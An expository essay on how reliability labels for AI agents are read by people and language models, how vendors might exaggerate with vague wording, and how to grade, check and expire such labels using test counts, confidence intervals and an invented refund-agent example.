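People often think AI is more accurate than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high on the multiple-choice questions.

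This seems to conflict with regressive reading, in which people take phrases such as "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the author intended. But the two findings measure different errors. Suppose an agent's actual success rate is *a*, its vendor uses a label to mean *d*, a manager thinks the vendor means *r*, and she herself expects a success rate of *b*. Her total error is:

$$b-a=(d-a)+(r-d)+(b-r)$$

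A manager's error about an agent's reliability is the sum of three terms: the vendor's error about its agent, the manager's misreading of the label, and the difference between what she thinks the vendor claims and what she believes. Suppose the vendor means 95% by "highly reliable", but the agent succeeds only 75% of the time in her shop. She takes the label to mean 88% and believes it. Her reading is regressive, seven points below what the vendor meant, but she still overestimates the agent by 13 points.

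The climate surveys measured *r* − *d*, while Steyvers and colleagues measured *b* − *a*. The explanations in their first experiment weren't designed to express a particular level of confidence, so there was no intended number to misread. They also chose questions that ranged from low to high model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. People who expected ordinary questions might have been less wrong about the models' accuracy on such questions.

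Participants were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their estimates scored only 0.59–0.60 on the same discrimination measure that Rabanser and colleagues used, where guessing scores about 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75–0.78.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal probabilities. Participants' estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people spot wrong answers. A long product page might make an agent seem more reliable without adding any evidence.

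The researchers then kept only cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Here, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Three verbal grades can therefore convey useful information if they match a good underlying measure.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, but better estimates did not lead to better answers. Most participants knew too little to correct the model. When participants changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that a refund may be wrong is useful only if the employee who checks it can determine the right decision.

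The experiment closest to supervising an agent is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). Its 210 participants judged whether an AI worker had placed the correct puzzle piece. When people couldn't see the board and read only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong placements. This share fell to 36% when the AI described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong placements, and people still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

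The doubts matched the wrong placements so well because the researchers added them knowing which placements were wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to add doubts, the warnings could do more harm than good. People respond to expressions of doubt even when they are in the wrong place, so a deployer should test an agent's warnings before using them to choose which work to review.

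### When people see a figure for the whole system

A few experiments give participants a success rate for the whole system, which is closer to a reliability label. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested such a rate alongside confidence in each prediction. With help from a model, 1,224 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60% accurate on a large data set, and others that it had been 90% accurate. Each prediction also came with a confidence score, which was always 50–80% for some participants and always 80–100% for others.

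The table shows how these figures affected 607 of the participants during the first 20 predictions. All 607 saw the same predictions, 11 of which were correct, and none had received feedback yet.

| Participants' response | Effect size of higher confidence | Effect size of higher stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction was correct | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Agreement with the model in the final answer | 0.12 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
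| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | 0.15 (uncertain) | 0.17 |
| Trust reported afterwards | no clear effect | 0.37 |

Higher confidence scores affected people's belief in individual predictions more than higher stated accuracy did, but stated accuracy had a clearer effect on whether they followed the model and how much they said they trusted it. Even so, raising stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the rate at which people switched to the model's answer by only 5.5 percentage points, and their belief in individual predictions by only 2.7 points. People also saw a confidence score and details of the couple, so it was reasonable for them not to rely entirely on the model's average accuracy.

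After 20 predictions, Rechkemmer and Yin told participants how many the model had got right, which was 11 in some groups and 19 in others. From then on, this observed accuracy generally affected whether people followed the model, and how much they trusted it, more than the model's confidence did. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that relying so heavily on only 20 predictions may be irrational. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) also found that stated and observed accuracy both affect trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy can depend on observed accuracy.

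Twenty results are enough to distinguish a very good model from a poor one. The plausible range for the true success rate is about 76–99% after 19 successes and 34–74% after 11. But 20 results are too few to check a label near the top of a scale. The refund agent succeeds 92% of the time, so it has a 19% chance of handling its first 20 refunds correctly. A manager who saw this might wrongly conclude that the vendor had understated the agent's reliability and stop the reviews.

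People may understand a success rate and still not use it well. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used analogies to explain a system's accuracy. Familiar analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 people that an AI system had been about 76% accurate in the past. The participants got 37% of visual puzzles right by themselves and 50% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these puzzles as the figure suggested, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. But everyone saw the same figure, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it helped.

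Human-factors researchers have also tested the effect of telling operators how reliable their automated equipment is, with mixed results. None of the AI experiments described here replaced the system's success rate with a word such as "reliable". Participants in these experiments also accepted or rejected answers one at a time, whereas a deployer may make one decision that covers thousands of tasks. The deployer has no confidence scores or individual cases to consider when making that decision, so a reliability label could have more influence than stated accuracy had in the experiments.

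### Language models as readers

A language model may read a vendor's label before any person does. A deployer could ask a model to summarise the documents of ten vendors, or to choose which of their agents to try. If the vendors use only verbal labels, the model has to interpret them.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models for the probability expressed by each of 11 words and phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with human averages collected by Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for most of them. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. If a vendor warned that overpayments were "possible", both readings would be far too high for an agent that overpays one customer in 500.

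The models generally gave higher numbers than people did, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The difference seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this was weak.

Models may also be less sensitive than people to whether a label describes success or failure. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' to about 96%. If these numbers carried over to agents, people would read "unlikely to fail" as a success rate 15 points higher than "likely to succeed", while models would read it as only about four points higher. A manager and a model could therefore rank the same two vendors differently.

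Asking a model to explain the probability it gave a label usually made its answers more consistent across attempts, but answers then differed more between models. The explanations also exposed some strange mistakes that a deployer could not have diagnosed from the number alone. For example, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the exact text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

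### The round-trip test

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. If a model turned 82 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error was seven points. Each model did this 150 times. With *x* as the original number and $\hat{x}$ as the number that came back, the score was:

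$$\text{average round-trip error}=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}|x_i-\hat{x}_i|$$

Some error is unavoidable because words are coarser than numbers. Even a perfectly consistent model that used *k* evenly spaced words would have an average error of 25/*k* points, or about 3.6 points for a seven-word scale. By comparison, a model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
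|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The last three models and one other did worse than always answering 50. Mistral 7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, which matters to a deployer who would use a cheap model to read long documents. The study doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

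Even a small round-trip error can be serious near the top of a reliability scale. Suppose one model summarizes a 98% success rate as "highly reliable", and another model reads that phrase as 93.5%. This 4.5-point error more than triples the apparent failure rate, from 2% to 6.5%. The table gives the average error over the whole scale from 0 to 100, so the error may be larger or smaller in the range that vendors care about.

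A model can interpret a label consistently and still misunderstand what a vendor means by it. If a model always treats "highly reliable" as 98%, it will do well on a round-trip test but misread a vendor who uses the phrase for 80–95%.

### What the model already takes to be true

A model's reading of a confidence word can depend on whether the claim fits what the model learned in training. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on sentences in which a named person called something "likely", "possible" and so on. The models had to estimate how probable that person thought it was, regardless of whether it was true. When the sentences were about unknown matters, such as whether someone's boss had two pets, seven of the models matched the typical human answers better than individual people usually did.

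The researchers then used general-knowledge statements that were either true or false. Six of the better models rated the same expressions an average of seven points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People's ratings differed much less overall. The models were apparently mixing their own view of the statement with the speaker's.

Even when no numbers are involved, a language model summarizing a text can change how certain a claim sounds, depending on what the claim is. In 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two similar passages in which scientists called a finding "probable". One finding was that humans are the main cause of climate change, and the headline said that scientists "conclude" this. The other was that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, and the headline said only that a study "suggests" a "possible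 link". Caution about a false medical claim is sensible, but a reader of the two headlines would not learn that the scientists had expressed the same certainty in both passages.

Something similar could happen when a model compares vendors. Suppose two vendors call their agents "highly reliable", but the model's training data contains much more praise for one of them. If the model read the label as 95% for that vendor and 88% for the other, the second agent would appear to fail more than twice as often. This is an inference from the experiment, and the effect may be weaker here because a model is unlikely to have as firm a view of a new agent as of the capital of Peru.

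The language of the documents may also matter. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that GPT-4's median reading of "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts, and its reading of "we doubt" differed by 40. They also gave GPT-4 small sets of measurements and asked it to choose a word for how likely another measurement was to fall in a given range. It did better than chance but tended to keep the same word when the probability changed. A vendor that has test results and cut points can avoid this problem by assigning labels with a fixed rule instead of asking a model to choose them.

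These experiments tested likelihood words in short sentences or on their own. The 11 expressions that Petridis and colleagues used did not include "reliable" or "capable", and none of the models had to choose an agent from vendors' documents. The studies also did not test whether printing a numerical range beside a label would correct a model's reading of it, as it often corrects a person's. Until someone tests this, a deployer can instruct the model to copy each vendor's failure rate, task and test conditions exactly, and to write "not stated" when the vendor gives only a verbal label.

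## Checking that a label is true and correctly read

A vendor's failure rate may be wrong or flattering even when copied exactly. The vendor chooses which tasks to test, how many to run and how to describe the result, and it earns more when buyers think well of its agent.

### Why a seller may prefer words

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested whether people who gain by persuading choose vaguer language. In their first experiment, 500 Americans sent messages to 500 others. Each sender saw a bar showing what share of the balls in a box were red, and had to tell a receiver how likely a red ball was. The sender prepared two messages, one with a percentage and one with a term such as "improbable" or "almost certain", and chose which to send. Sometimes the sender was more likely to win a bonus if the receiver's estimate was accurate, sometimes if it was high, and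 sometimes if it was low.

Senders chose words 14% of the time when they were paid for accuracy, 35% when they were paid for a high estimate and 40% when they were paid for a low one. Thaler and colleagues estimated the average rise at 25 percentage points after adjusting for differences between senders and between boxes.

Words seem to have let people exaggerate without telling an outright lie. For example, someone who knows that the chance of an event is 57% can defend calling it "probable", but not "66%" likely. When senders gained from a high estimate, 49% of the verbal messages were more than three percentage points too high, compared with 26% of the numerical ones. The verbal messages were judged by what the sender thought the words meant to other people.

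The table shows how far receivers' estimates were from the truth, on average, in percentage points.

| Message | Sender gained from accuracy | Sender gained from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| Words | 8.7 | 26.1 |

Half of the receivers knew what their sender stood to gain, but they adjusted too little for it. They may have adjusted slightly when the message was a percentage, but they made no detectable adjustment when it was in words. A receiver who knew that the sender wanted a high estimate would have done better to subtract 6 points after reading a percentage and 16 after reading words.

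In the second experiment, Thaler and colleagues asked 145 social scientists to describe the results of published policy studies to 66 government policymakers in five countries. When the social scientists had an incentive to be accurate, they used words such as "modest" or "substantial" instead of numbers 13% of the time. When they had an incentive to make the effect seem large, they did so 41% of the time, a rise of 29 points after adjustment. With the incentive to persuade, the numbers they gave were 13% larger, and the words they chose corresponded to numbers 49% larger. Policymakers' estimates of the effects rose by 22%.

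Thaler and colleagues point out that neither experiment measured how often experts exaggerate in ordinary work. The participants also dealt with each other only once, and anonymously. A vendor has a reputation to protect, but it also has far more to gain from exaggerating than a small bonus.

Printing a numerical band doesn't remove the temptation. In another version of the first experiment, senders chose between a percentage and a ten-point interval, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". They chose the interval 22% of the time when rewarded for accuracy and 51–54% of the time when rewarded for persuasion, an adjusted increase of 30 percentage points. If the chance is 57%, a sender can truthfully say "between 55 and 65 percent", which is centered on 60%, even though saying "60%" would be false.

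Similarly, a vendor whose agent succeeds 81% of the time can truthfully print "80–95%". A buyer who takes the midpoint will expect the agent to fail on 12.5% of tasks instead of 19%. A fixed scale limits the vendor more than the experiment limited its senders, who could choose between overlapping intervals such as 50–60% and 55–65%. But the vendor can still choose whether to publish the band or the exact rate. Senders in both experiments used vague formats more when the truth was unfavourable, so a buyer who sees only a band has some reason to suspect the agent is near the bottom of it.

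A briefing from the University of Warwick suggests combining words with numerical benchmarks, a combination that neither experiment tested. For an agent, the best benchmark is the number of failures and the number of tests, because anyone can calculate the range from them.

### What a test result can rule out

An honest vendor can also be lucky. If an agent's true failure rate is *f*, the chance that it fails exactly *x* times in *n* independent runs is:

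$$P(x)=\binom{n}{x}f^x(1-f)^{n-x}$$

Suppose an agent fails five of 500 runs, a measured rate of 1%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so over 10,000 tasks the deployer could see about 30 to 230 failures. The lower end is the failure rate that would produce five or more failures in 500 runs only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

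A test with no failures sets only an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 runs of a test about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Passing all 300 runs therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other tests with no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at 1.2% for 300 runs, because it allows only a 2.5% risk of error on that side.

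If a vendor awards a label only when the whole plausible range of failure rates meets the label's limit, the right label is **the band that contains the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval**. The table applies this rule to the draft scale for agents, on which F0 means a failure rate of 10% or more, F1 means 1% to just under 10%, and F2 means 0.1% to just under 1%.

| Test result | Measured failure rate | 95% interval | Grade |
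|---|---|---|---|
| 40 failures in 500 runs | 8% | 6–11% | F0 |
| 5 failures in 500 | 1% | 0.3–2.3% | F1 |
| 1 failure in 500 | 0.2% | 0.005–1.1% | F1 |
| No failures in 300 | 0% | 0–1.2% | F1 |
| No failures in 500 | 0% | 0–0.7% | F2 |
| 2 failures in 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.02–0.7% | F2 |

The risk of an undeserved grade stays at or below one in 40 only if the vendor fixes the number of runs in advance. If the vendor can stop testing as soon as the interval looks good, undeserved grades become more common.

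Under this rule, good agents with little testing will often miss the label they should get. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time belongs in F2, but in a test of 500 runs it qualifies only if it never fails, and the chance of that is only 8%. In a test of 2,000 runs, it can fail up to 11 times and still qualify, so its chance of getting the label rises to about 70%.

### Five runs of one task

These calculations assume independent runs, but benchmarks often repeat the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 airline tasks five times each. If an agent completed all 130 runs and the runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 2%. But if an agent that completes a task once will always complete it, the four repeats of each task add no information. The limit is then based on only 26 independent results and rises to about 11%.

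Most agents are somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). For *T* tasks with *K* runs each, the test is worth this many independent runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{TK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

A buyer can estimate ρ from two figures that Rabanser and colleagues' method already produces, the average success rate $\bar p$ and the outcome consistency *C*:

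$$\rho=1-\frac{1-C}{4\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Outcome consistency (*C*) is 0.64 and ρ is 0 for an agent with the same 90% chance of success on every task, while both values are 1 for an agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. An agent with a success rate of 80% and a *C* of 0.68 has a ρ of 0.5, so its 130 runs give about as much information as 43 independent runs. Estimating *C* from five runs per task makes it slightly too high, so the estimate of 43 is cautious.

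If every run in a test succeeds, the formula for ρ divides by zero, so the vendor can't use the results to estimate how much evidence the repeated runs add. A careful vendor would then count tasks instead of runs and publish the 11% limit. Repeated runs are still the way to measure consistency, but a claim about how the agent will do on new tasks has to be based on testing more tasks. If the agent had completed 130 different tasks once each, the 2% limit would be valid, provided the tasks weren't minor variations on a few templates.

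### Comparing labels with outcomes

Once agents are at work, deployers can check whether failures occur as often as the labels imply. The standard method is to group everything with the same label and compare the group's failure rate with the rate the label implies. The study of Canadian intelligence forecasts is a good model for this.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Each forecast had one of nine probabilities, from 0 to 10 out of 10. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the events had happened. For each category *k*, Mandel and Barnes compared the stated probability, $f_k$, with the share of its $N_k$ forecasts that came true, $\bar o_k$:

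$$\text{calibration index}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{9}N_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and the analysts scored 0.016. The square root of that gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Most of the gap came from underconfidence, meaning that events the analysts considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The underconfidence was worse for difficult and important forecasts.

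A consistent bias can be corrected. Mandel and Barnes moved most forecasts to a more extreme category on the same scale, for example from 7.5 to 9 out of 10, and the typical gap fell to 4.6 points. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They also warn that readers who have learned to adjust for an organisation's caution might keep doing so, which would correct the forecasts twice. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, again found very good calibration and some underconfidence in 2,013 verbal forecasts that the researchers had translated into numbers.

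Many forecasts were too vague to score. About 16% had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with a number, about 20% described the event too loosely for the experts to say clearly whether it had happened. Likewise, no record could prove a label wrong if the label doesn't define failure. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

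A company with many agents could build a similar table from its own records. These figures are invented.

| Grade | Agents | Tasks | Failures | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (1% to just under 10%) | 12 | 60,000 | 2,400 | 4% |
| F2 (0.1% to just under 1%) | 6 | 90,000 | 540 | 0.6% |
| F3 (0.01% to just under 0.1%) | 2 | 40,000 | 60 | 0.15% |

The F3 agents fail too often for their grade. Mandel and Barnes's index would give this error almost no weight, because the observed rate is only 0.05 percentage points above the band. But the company has at least 50% more failures than the grade allows. For rare failures, it makes more sense to compare the observed rate directly with the band.

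The average failure rate in the F2 row fits the label, but one of the six agents could still be mislabeled. That agent might have failed on 400 of 10,000 tasks, or 4%, while the other five failed on only 140 of 80,000. A vendor that sold all six would then have good average calibration despite one false label. The company should therefore also check each agent separately.

### One agent's record at work

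Suppose the refund shop's manager buys the agent for simple returns only, after the vendor reports ten failures in 500 tests. The measured failure rate is 2%, and the true rate is probably 1–4%. In the shop's first 1,000 simple returns, the agent fails 35 times. The interval for the shop's true rate is about 2.4–4.8%, which rules out exactly 2%. But this interval overlaps with the vendor's range, so the shop's record doesn't show that the vendor misreported anything.

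The 35 failures include only those that somebody noticed. Customers complain about late payments, but few will report an overpayment. The manager could have an employee check a random sample of completed refunds, including ones that nobody complained about, to estimate the full failure rate.

Adjusting for exposure, such as miles driven, can reverse a comparison, as Pan and colleagues show with self-driving cars tested on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times higher (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo).

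Failures in deployment may also come in clusters. For example, an outage in the order database could cause 15 refunds to fail in one afternoon. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the apparent improvement in Waymo's rate from no change. If the refund agent's failures varied as much, the shop's interval would widen to about 1.9–5.1%, and the shop could no longer rule out a rate of 2%.

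### Separating the rate from the evidence

Many labels have no place to show how much testing a success rate is based on. ODNI puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, but American experience suggests that separating them is not enough.

NIU (2024), a paper from the US National Intelligence University with information up to 2019, recounts how the rule came about. The 2007 version of ODNI's standards required analysts to state their confidence without defining it. Agencies mostly agreed on three levels but not on the criteria for them. All emphasised source quality, and some also considered the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Sentences that combined likelihood with confidence confused senior readers, so in 2013 officials ordered analysts to separate the two. NIU reports that the confusion continued and that analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default.

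Experiments point to the same problem. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave people descriptions of military operations that included both a likelihood and a confidence level. Numerical ranges helped participants understand the likelihood, but not the confidence level. Participants didn't correctly adjust the width of their estimates or their decisions about the operations to match the confidence level. In a later experiment with 510 people, Duke explained why the analyst was uncertain, and participants' approval of the operation then corresponded better to the confidence level.

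"Confidence" may confuse readers because it can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) separate the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information would change the judgement. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, a version of the same research, reports that even inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell these apart. People can therefore make these distinctions when someone explains them, but the label "high confidence" doesn't explain them by itself.

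For an agent, the vendor can express each meaning more directly. It can describe how it chose the test tasks, to show whether the evidence is relevant, and report the 95% interval, to give the range of reasonable estimates. The number of tests indicates how much new results would change the measured rate. If two agents both score 92%, one on 50 tests and one on 500, then 50 further successes would raise the first agent's rate to 96% and the second's to only 92.7%.

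The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so it can't replace the description of the tasks. A million easy tests would give a very narrow interval around a rate that is wrong for difficult work.

### When a label expires

A new model or tool should void a label, and Pan and colleagues add another such change, which is a change to the documents that an AI system consults. If the shop rewrites its refund policy, the vendor tested the agent under the old rules.

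Labels are harder to keep accurate for agents that modify themselves, because the vendor may not decide when they change. Pan and colleagues would treat every update that such an agent keeps as a new version, with independent tests and a comparison of failure rates before and after. Their proposal is based on engineering judgement, and they do not measure how quickly labels go out of date.

A brief retest after an update can miss a serious decline. If an update doubled the refund agent's failure rate from 2% to 4%, the agent would have a 23% chance of failing at most twice in 100 tests. The vendor should suspend the label until it has run enough tests to award it again under the original rule.

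A change in the task mix may need only arithmetic. When the agent handled every kind of request, it failed on 2% of simple returns and 62% of disputed purchases. If *d* is the share of disputes, its overall failure rate is:

$$f = 0.02(1-d)+0.62d = 0.02+0.6d$$

When disputes make up 10% of requests, the failure rate is 8%. It reaches 10% when disputes make up about 13% of requests, so a small shift in the mix of requests would make the label "fewer than one failure in ten" false. The vendor could print the 13% limit on the label. That limit holds only if the failure rate for each kind of request stays the same, and a new type of dispute could change those rates.

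Some changes are unannounced, so the deployer also needs an alarm. Suppose a larger shop handles 500 simple returns a week and expects ten failures. If it investigates every week with 19 or more failures, it will have a false alarm in fewer than one week in 100. If the failure rate doubles, the shop has about a 60% chance of noticing in the first week. A lower trigger would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. For deployers who don't monitor their agents at all, a fixed expiry date on the label is a sensible safeguard.

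### Asking deployers what they understood

A true and current label can still lead to bad decisions if deployers misread it. The vendor can check for this by asking deployers what failure rate they infer from the label and what action they would take.

Forecasting research offers a precedent for asking about the rate. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner and colleagues had analysts read verbal forecasts and estimate the probabilities the words implied. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) built on this method to compare experts' reports with a prediction market. Both studies used the inferred probabilities to score the forecasts. A vendor already knows what rate its label stands for, so it can compare readers' estimates with that rate to check whether they understand the label.

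Participants should be people who make this kind of decision, and they should see the label exactly as it appears on the product page. For the simple-returns label, the vendor could ask, "According to this label, how many of 1,000 simple returns will the agent probably get wrong?" An answer from 10 to 40 would match the 1–4% range. If people answer with a range instead, the vendor could score it using the agreement measures used for forecasts.

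The vendor then asks deployers whether they would leave the agent unattended or have an employee review every refund, assuming that reviewers catch every mistake. It should ask this twice, with different costs. If a review costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, reviewing every refund saves money only if the agent gets more than 10% of them wrong. This agent's error rate is lower, so it should work alone. If a mistake costs $200, the threshold drops to 0.5%. The agent's error rate is above that, so an employee should review every refund. Someone who always chooses review out of caution will get the first case wrong.

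Suppose 50 managers take part, with these results:

| Inferred failures in 1,000 | Right action in both cases | Wrong action in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10–40 | 33 | 6 |
| Any other number | 7 | 4 |

Six managers understood the rate but still chose wrongly. A worked example of the costs might help them, but clearer numbers wouldn't. Seven misread the rate but chose correctly because the thresholds in the two cases were far from the agent's true rate. With a threshold of 5%, the same misreading could lead to an expensive wrong choice.

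In all, 40 of the 50 chose correctly, but the interval for that 80% is about 66–90%, so a small reader check is imprecise, just as a small test of an agent is. To find out whether a change helps, the vendor should randomly assign new participants to the old label or the revised one. For example, it could print "highly reliable" above the numbers for half of the participants and see whether more people in that half than in the other leave the agent unattended when they shouldn't.

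### A complete label

The label below brings these checks together for the refund agent. All of the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, version 2.1 |
| Task | Simple returns with complete order records; not disputed purchases |
| Unit | One refund request, from complaint to payment |
| Failure | Wrong decision, wrong amount, wrong recipient or late payment |
| Supervision | None during the tests; the agent passed no requests to staff |
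| Evidence | 500 different requests, chosen at random from 40 shops in May 2026; each run once and graded by an outside firm |
| Result | 10 failures (2%); true rate probably 1–4% |
| Grade | F1: at least 1 failure in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10 |
| Harm | 9 late payments costing under $10 each; 1 overpayment of $50 |
| Rare failures | Overpayments could affect up to 1.1% of requests; no payments to fraudsters in the tests, but the rate could be up to 0.7% |
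| Expiry | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund policy; 31 May 2027 at the latest |
| Reader check | 40 of 50 managers chose the right action in both test cases |

A product page could show the task, result, harm and expiry first, with the other items below. The reader check should use the layout buyers will see.

The shop manager's threshold of 3% is inside the label's 1–4% range, so the label doesn't settle her decision. She could have an employee review every refund at first and record what the agent would have done alone. If the agent fails on 40 of the first 2,000, the range narrows to about 1.4–2.7%, and she can stop the routine reviews.
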